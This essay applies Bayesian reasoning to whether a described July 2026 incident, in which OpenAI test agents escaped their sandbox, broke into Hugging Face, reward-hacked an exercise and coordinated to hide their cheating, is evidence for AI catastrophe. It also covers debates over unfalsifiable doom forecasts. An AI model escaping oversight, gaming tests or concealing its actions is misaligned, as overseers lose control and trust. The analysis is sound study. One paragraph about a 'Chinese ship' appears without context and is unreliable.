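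A panel suits questions of cause and intent that require judgement, where the reasons matter as much as the result. It can publish how its members voted, which gives readers more information than a yes or no. But a panel is slow, and the author should name its members before any incident happens. By August 2026, most people qualified to judge the July break-in had already publicly given their opinion of it.

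Questions tiered by severity handle an incident's size most neatly. Scrooge McDuck, a Manifold user, complains in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that markets on human extinction are more like opinion polls, since anyone who bet on yes would be dead before collecting. He wrote a series of questions about smaller disasters, each with a higher death toll than the last. If an AI killed 2,000 people, the question about 1,000 deaths would resolve to yes and the one about 10,000 to no, and nobody would have to award half credit. Tiers also expose careless forecasting. At one point the prices implied a 56 percent chance of at least 10,000 deaths but only a 55 percent chance of at least 1,000, which is impossible because the first outcome includes the second, though few people had traded on either question.

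Questions about death tolls would have missed the July incident, because nobody died. A series of questions meant to catch such incidents needs lower thresholds and should measure loss of control as well as harm. The first could ask whether an agent will leave its test environment without permission, and the second whether it will break into another organisation's systems. The third could require at least $10 million in damage and list which costs count. The fourth could ask whether a model will keep running for a week somewhere its developer cannot switch it off. Based on what is publicly known, the July incident would resolve the first two questions as yes and the other two as no.

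## Is a partial incident evidence for the catastrophe that was predicted?

Answering questions like these would settle which predictions came true in July 2026, but not whether people should now be more confident in the view behind the gravest ones, that AI is heading for a catastrophe. Someone who wrote in 2024 that AI agents would attack an outside company by the end of 2025 was wrong, but an attack seven months late is still some evidence for the reasoning behind that prediction. A prediction can also come true for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Someone who expected a break-in because AI companies are careless about security was right, and could still think that talk of extinction is nonsense.

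### How far should an incident shift anyone's belief?

Whether a partial incident is evidence for the predicted catastrophe depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the incident if one view is true divided by its probability if a rival view is true. A ratio above 1 supports the first view, and a ratio of 1 supports neither.

Suppose a reader gives a 20 percent chance to an alarming view, on which AI is on its way out of human control, and 80 percent to a rival view on which it isn't. The alarming view gives a 90 percent chance that AI agents will attack an outside company by a certain date. The rival view gives 60 percent. If the attack happens, the reader's belief in the alarming view should become

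$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.18}{0.66} \approx 27\%$$

The ratio here is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, so the attack raises belief by seven percentage points, even though it sounds like a vindication. If the attack had been only 10 percent likely under the rival view, the ratio would be 9 and belief would rise to 69 percent. The same attack would be stronger evidence only because it was less likely under the rival view.

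If the date had passed without an attack, belief in the first case should have fallen to 6 percent:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.02}{0.34} \approx 6\%$$

A quiet period would have lowered the reader's confidence in the view about twice as much as the attack raised it, because an attack was 90 percent likely if the view was right. Before the date, the reader thought an attack 66 percent likely. Averaging the reader's confidence after each possible result, weighted by the chance of that result, gives the 20 percent the reader started with. This average always equals the starting confidence, so anyone who counts an incident in favour of a view has to count its absence against the view. The rule can't be applied to a warning with no deadline, because there is never a day on which the absence starts to count.

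Pueyo (2026), in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, points out that decentralised finance has lost little to attacks by historical standards, although it runs on public software that holds people's money and is a prime target for malicious AI. Some commentators say this is because AI attackers and AI defenders try the same methods, so neither gets ahead. Pueyo doesn't know whether that is true. Even if it is, anyone who would have cited a wave of such thefts as proof of the danger should lower their estimate of it somewhat, because there has been no such wave.

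Sceptics can also hold their view in such a way that no incident could ever count against it, which is what critics say about warnings of catastrophe. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom worries about people so convinced that AI agents cannot act independently that, now that some have, they resort to saying "it's all just lies".

### More than one kind of sceptic

The example includes only one rival view, but people held at least two before July, and these led to very different predictions. One, which Scott Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten, is that language models have no goals of their own. Many people held this view for about five years. They reasoned that a model predicts the next word, which in practice means imitating people, and that a model imitating a nice assistant will be nice. On this view, agents are very unlikely to attack a company to pass a test.

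The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thought the attack didn't need a leading model. Ptacek believed that a freely downloadable model from 2025, given the right hacking tools, could escape in the same way and break into most networks. On this account, the incident was surprising only to people who had assumed that OpenAI's test environments were more secure.

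Suppose a reader gives each of these sceptical views 40 percent and the alarming view 20. The figures are invented.

| View | Belief before | Chance it gave to the incident | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is on its way out of human control | 20 percent | 90 percent | 39 percent |
| Models are capable and labs' security is poor | 40 percent | 60 percent | 52 percent |
| Language models have no goals of their own | 40 percent | 10 percent | 9 percent |

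The incident leaves the reader with almost no belief in the view that models have no goals. Belief in the alarming view almost doubles, but the poor-security view still ends up with more than half of the reader's belief.

This matters for arguments from track records. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, asks readers to choose between experts who see AI as a hoax or a bubble, and have been wrong for more than a decade, and experts who say things that sound insane but have been right for just as long. Bregman once agreed with critics who called ChatGPT "spicy autocomplete", and has reason to trust them less now. But it is easy to have a better record than people who thought AI was a hoax, and the comparison leaves out people like Ptacek, who took AI's abilities seriously and blamed the labs' security.

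Alexander calls the break-in "the world's most predictable thing", but if every view predicted it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the break-in favors no view over another. Alexander more or less accepts this in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, and finds it hard to understand the worldview of people who changed their minds. However, people who had thought such an attack nearly impossible were right to change their minds.

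### Four links in the argument

A break-in is a long way from the end of humanity. The argument that connects them needs at least four things to be true:

1. An AI system acts against its developers' intent.
2. It is able to do serious harm.
3. Nobody stops it.
4. The harm grows without limit.

The July 2026 incident is mostly evidence about whether AI acts against its developers' intent. ExploitGym's instructions were to solve each exercise by the intended method, which contradicts some people's reply that the agents were only doing what OpenAI had told them to do. David Spies, whose analysis Alexander summarises, found a flaw in the test that partly explains the agents' behaviour. Several ways into a piece of software might work, but the exercise didn't say which one was intended, and a grading program failed any answer that used a different one. The agents therefore had reason to expect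 that honest work would often fail.

They may still have known that they were breaking the rules. Alexander cites an earlier case at Anthropic, in which the model Claude Mythos came across the answers to a test it was taking. Researchers happened to be running a tool that turns a model's internal activity into words, and the output showed the model planning how to hide what it had done. That was a different company's model, so the case shows only that it is possible for a model to know it is breaking the rules.

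Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned that people who claimed too much about the incident would look foolish when more evidence came out. Many of Shlegeris's acquaintances were saying that the incident proved current alignment techniques, the methods for making AI behave as intended, don't work. Shlegeris suspected that OpenAI had never applied these techniques to some of the models involved, in which case the July incident could not show that they fail. This was a guess made before the investigation, and Shlegeris also thought that models trained with these techniques might well have done something similar.

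The July incident added less evidence that AI can do serious harm than it seemed to. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) found that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already given reason to expect that leading models could carry out this kind of attack. These predate the attack, so hindsight can't have changed them. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers called the attack noisy, old-school and stoppable. OpenAI's account makes it sound more impressive, because the agents also found and used previously unknown flaws. People who hadn't followed the benchmarks may have learned a lot from the incident, but only what specialists already believed.

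The evidence on whether people can stop a misbehaving AI is mixed. The agents were active for days before anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening. Elcomsoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* relays the company's description of how they directed the attack through public online services, moving from one to another as they went. Alexander and Pueyo both wrote that the agents had obtained what they were after before Hugging Face reacted, though Forlini's later report credits Hugging Face's staff with stopping them. Once OpenAI knew, it switched off the research model, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it, and nobody has reported that the model resisted. But a catastrophe would require an AI that people can't stop even when they try, and for most of the July incident nobody at OpenAI was trying. The incident also doesn't show whether such a model would resist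 being switched off if that meant failing its test, a question Alexander raised.

The July incident is almost no evidence about harm that grows without limit. The agents had the narrow purpose of passing a hacking test, which did not require them to seize power stations or get rid of people. The damage at Hugging Face was also narrow.

### Multiplying the links

If the catastrophe needs all four, its probability is the four probabilities multiplied together, each of them assuming that the ones before it are true. Here is how July might change a reader's estimates, again with invented numbers:

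| Link | Before July | After July |
|---|---|---|
| Acts against its developers' intent | 60 percent | 95 percent |
| Is able to do serious harm | 80 percent | 90 percent |
| Nobody stops it | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| The harm grows without limit | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| All four | 2.9 percent | 5.1 percent |

The reader is now nearly certain that AI will disobey and can do harm, but the estimated probability of catastrophe has risen by only about two percentage points. Complete certainty about both would bring it only to 6 percent. For a reader who started with 90 percent for each of the last two links, the same evidence would raise the estimate from 39 to 69 percent. Two people can therefore agree about everything that happened in July and still give very different probabilities of catastrophe, because most of their disagreement is about steps that the incident didn't test.

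Pueyo argues that this calculation is too cautious because the warners based their four guesses on one theory. That theory, *instrumental convergence*, holds that almost any goal gives an AI reason to take the same intermediate steps: cheat, hack, get onto the internet, copy itself there, and finally neutralise the humans who might interfere. The agents took the first three. If that makes the theory more credible, Pueyo argues, it also makes the remaining steps more likely, so the figures in the last two rows of the table should rise too.

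The reasoning is sound, but the size of the increase depends on what else explains the first three steps. Agents that have learned in training to get a high score by any available means will cheat and hack whether or not the rest of the theory is true. An AI copying itself somewhere its makers can't reach would be much better evidence, because a narrow drive to pass tests gives it less reason to do that.

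Pueyo also gives reasons from outside the incident to think unlimited harm is less likely. AI systems are improving themselves over months or years rather than the hours Pueyo had once feared. They need chips and electricity, and the capacity to supply both takes time to build. And they learned from human language, which carries human values.

Pueyo's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone went down that summer because, although the hack was frightening, people finally seemed to be reacting. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. As Alexander reads it, the same letter raised Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival by several percentage points. An incident that makes the danger look more real can therefore also make the catastrophe less likely, if it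 frightens people into preventing it.

### Cowen's reassurance and Alexander's reply

The economist Tyler Cowen recalled in an August column for The Free Press that when a friend asked what could stop AI's advance or significantly slow it down, he answered "Not much". In July he took some reassurance from how little harm the Hugging Face break-in had done. As Alexander presents the argument, the first serious case of AI agents attacking an outsider was mild, so people should consider the danger less severe than they did before.

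Alexander answered with three comparisons. A doctor tells a patient to have an early cancer removed at once, and the first symptom the patient notices is a slight cough. Japan attacks Pearl Harbor as some people had warned, and the first bomb lands on an empty part of a battleship. Forecasters warn of a hurricane, and the first cloud to reach the town brings light rain. It wouldn't make sense to relax in any of these cases. Cancers and hurricanes get worse after a mild start, while an air raid gives the attacker many more chances to hit something. Alexander argues that once people know a danger is real, they can judge how bad it is from everything else they know about it instead of relying on one example. For AI, that means what people know about hacking and the fact that AI keeps getting better.

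The comparisons show that a mild first incident doesn't prove the danger is small, but they assume much of what is in dispute. Doctors know how cancers develop because they have seen millions of them, and the patient in the story already has a diagnosis. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so there is no record of how many begin with a small break-in, or of how many small break-ins lead to nothing. Experience with hacking suggests that worse attacks will follow, perhaps on hospitals or power grids, but it doesn't suggest extinction, because no hack has come close to causing it.

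Cowen and Alexander really disagree about a likelihood ratio, which is how probable a mild first attack is under the alarming view compared with the rival view. After an attack that was 60 percent likely under the rival view, belief in the alarming view stood at 27 percent. Suppose the attack was mild, and that under the rival view any first attack had a 95 percent chance of being mild. If that chance was 80 percent under the alarming view, because trouble would be expected to start small, belief slips to 24 percent. If it was only 30 percent, belief falls to 11 percent, which is lower than before the attack. At about 63 percent, the mildness exactly cancels out the effect of the attack.

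Cowen's reassurance is therefore justified against some warnings but not others. People who feared that the first AI to escape would become unstoppable within hours should have been surprised by what happened in July and should now be less confident, but those who expected a series of increasingly serious incidents have no reason to be less confident. If a warning never specified whether trouble would start small, a mild incident can't count against it and, for the same reason, counts only a little in its favor.

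Others found reassurance in how the incident ended, without concluding that it was minor. Stratechery, a business newsletter, called the takeaways "more encouraging than people realize". Marginal Revolution's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face*, a post on the economics blog that Cowen co-founded, calls the breach very serious but "error-correcting", since people detected the attack, contained it and made it public. It adds that Hugging Face bore the consequences of OpenAI's experiment. That is a complaint about fairness, but it also weakens the case for reassurance, because a company has less reason to correct a mistake when somebody else bears the consequences.

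Cowen has also challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could act on. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) replied that the investment advice he had received from people in AI safety was mostly bullish, and that following tips like "buy Nvidia" had paid off. If AI's critics and enthusiasts both expect AI companies to boom in the next few years, a rise in Nvidia's share price shows that both were right about demand for chips, but it is little evidence about whether AI is dangerous because its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

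### Evidence that changed a mind

Joshua Gans, another economist, did change position. He had been an optimist who doubted that an AI would wipe out humanity in pursuit of a trivial goal. He thought the feared harms would come only with AI powerful enough to be very useful, so governments shouldn't hold it back on the basis of an explanation alone. They should wait for evidence, then act decisively if harm was imminent.

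On August 30, after reading METR and Redwood's analysis, Gans (2026) concluded in *It's worse* that the time to stop waiting had come, much sooner than he had imagined. He wrote that someone who argues for waiting takes on a responsibility to update when the evidence appears. This applies the rule about incidents and their absence, but "harm around the corner" has no threshold, so a reader who had shared his earlier view could reasonably keep waiting after reading the same report.

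The known damage had barely changed between July and the end of August. Gans was troubled by the agents' conduct, particularly that hundreds of them worked together to hide their cheating and that some gave up their own results to help. The journalist Mathew Ingram also became more worried, going from undecided after the first news to "very worried" once two detailed reports were out. Both had good reason to respond to the new details, because poor security alone doesn't lead anyone to expect agents to organise and conceal what they are doing.

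The way people heard those details may also have mattered. Gans recommended a summary by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote of three "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objected strongly to this way of telling the story in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026). He reprinted an argument by the neuroscientist Anil Seth that the agents did not get excited, want things or die, because they are software. Seth agreed that they had done unexpectedly bad things, but he feared that describing them as people distracts from OpenAI's lax precautions and leads readers to misunderstand why the incident happened.

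Marcus also quoted the investor Jared Kubin, who retold the events in less dramatic terms. OpenAI had let thousands of agents write to a shared folder to speed up their work, and the agents left text files in it. They got into Hugging Face with the help of 14 working access keys that people had left in public code. When the agents' traffic crashed an internal server on July 4, somebody found unauthorised administrator accounts and wiped the machine.

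Whether the agents felt anything makes no difference to the argument for catastrophe, which concerns what AI does. A program that hides its tracks because training rewarded high scores can do as much damage as one that "desperately" wants to hide them. But the choice of words affects how far people generalise. Saying that a civilisation arose implies that something like it will probably arise wherever large numbers of agents work, while saying that some agents misused a shared folder implies that removing the folder might be enough. Patel and Kubin accept most of the same facts about July but imply different things about next year. A company could test which of them is right by taking away the shared storage and seeing whether its agents find another way to coordinate.

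### Near misses as comfort and as warning

Risk researchers define a *near miss* as an event that could well have ended in disaster but, by luck, didn't. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have found that people often take comfort from such events when they should not. In experiments they published in 2008, participants judged a manager whose project had escaped failure by luck much as they judged one whose project had simply succeeded.

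Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin showed in 2012 that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. They studied decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger next time and chose riskier options. When people instead saw it as a disaster that almost happened, they did not feel this false comfort and took more precautions. The pattern held for people with different levels of real experience with the hazards.

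Both interpretations of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident appeared within weeks. Marginal Revolution's word "error-correcting" fits the view that it was a disaster that did not occur. Haggstrom called relief that nothing truly bad had happened "exactly the wrong reaction." The experiments suggest that such wording can change what people do about a risk, but they can't show which interpretation is accurate, since that depends on how much of the outcome was luck.

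The Chinese ship is closer to a textbook near miss, and an assessment of it has to count two pieces of evidence that point in opposite directions. The first is that officials caught the error. A catch is about twice as likely if their checks stop 99 percent of such errors as if they stop half, so it favours the reassuring view by that ratio. The second is that the faulty report had already passed every earlier stage and set forces in motion, which is much more likely if the earlier checks are poor.

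### The incidents nobody hears about

All of this reasoning is based on incidents that became public. In July Platformer called the attack the first *publicly known* case of its kind. That qualification mattered because the earliest of Anthropic's three cases dated from April. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covered both companies' cases, which had become public in the reverse of the order in which they began.

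The Hugging Face attack became known because a victim outside OpenAI noticed it and reported it to law enforcement. Alexander raised the possibility that OpenAI confessed only because investigators would have found out anyway, and Pueyo suspects that many other incidents stay hidden. There is no proof of either. Platformer reports that OpenAI later voluntarily gave three outside researchers six days of access, which led to a 91-page report. Most of what changed Gans's mind came from that report. If OpenAI had refused them access, the incident would have been just as serious but much weaker as public evidence.

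Secrecy affects the two halves of the likelihood calculation differently. Go back to the reader with a 20 percent belief, and to views that give an attack chances of 90 and 60 percent, but suppose that only half of all attacks become public. The chances of hearing about one are then 45 and 30 percent. The ratio is still 1.5, so news of an attack raises belief to 27 percent as before. Silence now means much less:

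$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.55}{0.2 \times 0.55 + 0.8 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.11}{0.67} \approx 16\%$$

If companies had disclosed every incident, a period without reports would have lowered belief to 6 percent. Companies that don't disclose their incidents therefore deprive sceptics of their best evidence, because a year without reports is reassuring only if companies would have reported any incidents.

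The public probably hears about too few incidents, and about worse ones than average, because attacks that hurt an outsider are more likely to come out than misbehaviour that stays on a company's own machines. A list of incidents also leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong. Three break-ins in a thousand tests and three in ten million would look the same in the news, but they would be very different evidence about how often AI agents turn against their instructions.

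## Are warnings of AI catastrophe unfalsifiable?

Some critics of AI catastrophe warnings make a more basic complaint than vagueness. They call the theory behind the warnings *unfalsifiable*, meaning that nothing that might happen, whether an incident or a year without one, could count against it.

### The charge

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argued in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the warnings in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unfalsifiable. Their paper appeared about eight months before the Hugging Face break-in. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and critics had told them that their work would destroy the world. The book they criticized, also from 2025, is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI trained by anything like today's methods to end up with preferences alien to ours.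 Once it is more powerful than humans, they argue, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

Barnett and colleagues want a theory about how training shapes AI to make testable predictions about the AI that exists now. They admit it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. But they argue that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and it is rarely caught plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly talk from a chatbot is poor evidence, because its makers repeatedly trained it to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning could explain away anyone's good behaviour. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should take that idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

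Barnett had made a similar argument earlier, in an online exchange about MIRI. He put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20 percent, and believed several people at MIRI put it above 80 percent unless the world paused AI development. He argued that anyone so confident about the outcome should be able to predict something new about the years before it, so that others could check the theory. He knew of no major MIRI prediction in 20 years that had passed such a check.

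Barnett and colleagues don't list the evidence that would change their minds, but their essay implies some. They would presumably be more worried if people found AIs plotting against them in ordinary use, or if models misbehaved in ways that humans never do. It would also count against their view if AI suddenly went from being too weak to resist control to being able to destroy humanity.

Barnett and colleagues' charge that the theory is unfalsifiable conflicts with their criticism that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, or how easily companies could make them friendly. If those were failed predictions, the theory was falsifiable and did badly. Barnett and colleagues answer that it makes no difference whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their old claims or had always been vague. The difference matters, because anyone can expose a reinterpretation by looking up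 the old text.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use current evidence. In an online appendix to the book, they list six kinds of misbehaviour that they say fit "alien drives" and don't fit the view that AI is easy to make nice. These include blackmail by one model and regular cheating on coding tasks by another. Since they count such behaviour as evidence for the theory, they would have to count it as evidence against the theory if the behaviour stopped.

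People who give these warnings can fairly give bad behaviour more weight than good. Suppose a nice model behaves well in 99 conversations out of 100 and an alien one in 97. One good conversation barely helps to tell them apart, while one bad conversation favours the alien view by three to one. But good behaviour must still be given some weight. A hundred good conversations in a row, if independent, would favour the nice view by nearly eight to one.

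### Is the ending easier to predict than the way there?

MIRI's defenders reply that an ending can be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead, but climatologists can make reasonable forecasts of the climate in 2100. Someone playing the chess program Stockfish can't foresee its moves but can be sure of losing. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute may decay at any moment, yet the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion.

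These examples are convincing because physicists have watched huge numbers of atoms decay and Stockfish has beaten many humans. Barnett answered that no comparable evidence supports a forecast of extinction. He also thought the chess comparison assumed most of what was in dispute: that a single AI will face a united humanity, that it will want to win, and that winning means killing everyone rather than just gaining more resources.

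A good forecast of a final outcome usually comes with forecasts of what happens before it. Climatologists who make projections for 2100 also make them for 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can work out where it will be next month, but not what colour it is. So it is fair to ask MIRI for the predictions its own theory implies, but not for every detail of the next decade.

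The reply does support the more modest claim that minds smarter than ours are possible and could be dangerous. Leonardo da Vinci reasoned in a similar way when he guessed that people would one day fly because birds do, and he didn't need to know what an aeroplane would look like. Barnett accepted that such minds are possible and could be dangerous, but he objected to going from there to a probability above 80 percent.

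### When two views agree about the near term

Some defenders of these warnings treat falsifiability as a relation between two theories. If optimists and pessimists both expect the next three years to bring better models, more cheating on tests and a few break-ins, what happens in those years can't show which side is right. On this view, neither theory is more unfalsifiable than the other.

They also think the critics have moved the goalposts. MIRI long held that AI as capable as humans was coming and that it would kill everyone, when most people doubted both claims. As the first claim began to look right, critics kept doubting the second and started calling it unfalsifiable. MIRI deserves credit for the first claim, but its critics also remember that Yudkowsky expected a small group to write a self-improving AI "in a basement" and mocked the neural-network approach that later succeeded.

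This reply is a weak defense of a theory that someone holds with 95 percent confidence. If two theories have predicted the same observations so far, those observations can't be a reason to prefer one theory that strongly. The confidence has to come from argument alone or from observations on which the theories differed, and people who rely on such observations should be able to name them.

A claim that is hard to check can still be true. If nobody can test "AI will kill everyone" today, nobody can test its denial either, and the lack of a test can't be evidence against both. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems. If a person can work out how an AI might behave well in training and differently afterwards, a future AI might work it out too, even if current models can't. "There's no evidence" is a weak answer to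 that argument. But the argument only makes the danger plausible, and someone who is nearly certain of it needs more support.

### Does the reassuring view take any risks?

Barnett and colleagues explain all six of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples as human behaviour, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. But people have misbehaved in so many ways that it is hard to think of any misbehaviour a theory of "human drives" would rule out. Some of the July agents gave up their own results to help the group, which an optimist could interpret as human and a pessimist as alien.

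Their faith in gradual improvement is hard to test for a similar reason. They expect engineers to make AI safe as they did cars and planes, by using it, finding problems and fixing them. Any incident that people can recover from then looks like the process working. Confident estimates on this side can be as poorly supported as those on the other. Another commenter put the chance that one being would dominate all others within ten years below 0.001 percent, and called this upper bound "just a guess".

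The reassuring view becomes falsifiable once someone specifies the size of the catastrophe and a date. For example, "AI will not kill a million people before 2035" could turn out false on any day until then.

### Three senses of "unfalsifiable"

People use the word for at least three different situations.

In the first, no observation could refute the claim. "AI could one day kill us all" is compatible with a century of harmless AI. MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, implied that an AI could be charismatic and could do interesting things over the internet without a robot body. Both ideas have held up, but an uncharismatic AI in 2025 would not have disproved the idea about charisma, because a more charismatic one might have appeared later.

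In the second, only waiting could refute the claim. "AI will kill everyone by the end of 2035" is false if anyone is alive in 2036. It is an ordinary prediction with an inconvenient date, and the wait should change people's minds gradually. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance to catastrophe in the next 20 years and thinks every year equally dangerous. After ten safe years, the chance that it is still coming should be

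$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.50} \approx 33\%$$

In the third, nobody would survive to record the refutation. This applies to the reassuring claim that "AI will never wipe out humanity", which only extinction could refute, rather than to the alarming claim.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't quite fit any of these. If somebody builds a superintelligence by current methods and people are still alive years later, the title is clearly wrong. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't want anyone to run this experiment, because they believe it would be fatal. They would also need to define "it" beforehand, or they could answer that the AI was not yet the kind they meant.

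Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* raises the separate problem that no outcome would show a 30 percent chance of doom to be mistaken. That is true of any single probability between 0 and 100 percent, including a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow. People trust the rain forecast because they can check hundreds of others like it, but no such collection exists for human extinction.

### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable to use?

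Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none works for extinction by AI.

One way to estimate the risk is to count similar events in the past, known as a *reference class*. Car insurers do this with accidents. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

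Another approach is to calculate the probability of a catastrophe from a tested theory. Astronomers have never seen a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but they can estimate the risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming. Nobody has comparable data or a tested theory for AI.

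That leaves forecasters' own judgements, which vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. A quarter of the experts said 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter said 12 percent or more. Superforecasters, people trained in forecasting and known for doing it well, had a median of 0.38 percent.

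Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions can't settle who is right, because overestimating the probability of rare events barely affects a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. The second is wrong on only about one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two answered different sets of questions, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to identify the better forecaster with 95 percent reliability.

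This overstates the problem. A grader could look only at events to which someone gave a 1 percent chance. If each really had a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none of 300 such events would happen. If the 1 percent forecasts were accurate, the chance that none happened would be only about 5 percent, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The real difficulty is again the missing reference class, because the events would have to resemble human extinction closely enough to show anything about a person's skill at forecasting it, and nobody has 300 events like that.

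Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that everyone makes forecasts, including people who decline to give numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. They also say that the 15 percent figure given by Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, is about a thousand times too high for them to call it optimistic, which implies that their own limit for optimism is roughly 0.015 percent.

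Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* adds that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 percent. Most people find that absurd, which shows they know something relevant, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. They already have a rough probability in mind, and a number would convey it more clearly than "unlikely" does.

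Numbers also expose inconsistencies, as one of Hickman's own examples happens to show. One person puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million, and another puts it at 10 percent. The first gives a 1 percent chance to a cyberattack that uses AI and shuts down the US power grid for a day, and the second gives it 80 percent. After the attack happens, Hickman has the first person raise the chance of extinction to one in a thousand and the second raise it to 10.2 percent. But the first person's figures are inconsistent. A 1 percent chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, already gives a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction, ten times the original estimate. If this person had used only words, moving from "extremely unlikely" to "very unlikely", nobody could have spotted the mistake.

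Someone who refuses to give a probability is still making a judgement, even if it is hidden, but stating the number doesn't make the judgement reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can put probabilities on unique events, but they object to governments restricting people's freedom because of guesses that nobody can justify to those affected. That standard is reasonable, though a government that doesn't regulate AI is also relying on a guess. Cosmos Institute recommends measures that depend less on the exact figure, such as cheap, reversible steps and thresholds for observable harms.

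### Who had predicted July 2026 in writing?

Barnett had asked MIRI for predictions about the years leading up to an AI catastrophe, and the July break-in is a chance to see who had made any. Pueyo called it "exactly what doomers predicted", and the title of the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* makes a similar claim. Klonick (2026) was more sceptical, and in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* saw the real lesson as self-serving hype rather than AI going rogue. All three wrote after the event, so none of these statements is a forecast.

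In a passage of their 2025 book that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a time "before", when AI is weak and "can't escape onto the internet", from a time "after", when it could kill everyone. The July agents did reach the internet but were nowhere near able to kill everyone, so on a literal reading they belong to neither period. A defender could reply that the passage lists escape together with self-improvement and inventing new biotechnology, and that only an AI capable of all three belongs to the "after". That reading is fair, but it means the "before" could last a long time and include many incidents.

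Barnett and colleagues had predicted something similar in November 2025. They expected a period in which AIs could resist control in some circumstances but not in others, while people noticed the problems and corrected them. They also named *reward hacking*, getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, as one of the most plausible future risks. The July agents were trying to do this, so their essay, which argued against the doomers, described part of the incident quite well.

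Neither side deserves much credit for expecting reward hacking in general, because it is an old problem. A commenter cites a 1998 paper in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. The program received a reward for getting closer but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles.

*How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's first statement, which described the attack as the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. But Pueyo recalls that everybody expected such attacks to begin with freely downloadable models, while the leading companies' models helped with defence. If so, the industry correctly forecast the method of attack but expected a different kind of model to carry it out.

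Barry reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.6 Sol able to take over a realistic simulation of a corporate network, work that would take human experts several days. There was less evidence about whether a model would choose to attack someone. The institute had recently described one suggestive case, in which a model accidentally given an impossible hacking exercise tried to get into the system running the test.

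*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, says it makes concrete predictions so that people can later judge who was right. No AI agents escape in its entries for 2026, when the fictional company's security worry is infiltration by Chinese spies. Escape comes up only in the entry for January 2027.

Some other details in the scenario are closer to what happened in July. In late 2025 the fictional company's AI hides evidence of a failed task to get better ratings, though only in "a few rigged demos". In March 2027 the company trains an AI on research problems that it has to solve together with "a thousand other copies". The company arranges this teamwork itself, whereas the real agents in July teamed up against OpenAI's wishes.

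The scenario's best prediction was about motive. According to Astral Codex Ten, it predicted that training AI on tasks such as coding and hacking would give the AI goals based on succeeding at them. That was a risky prediction when many people thought language models had no goals of their own.

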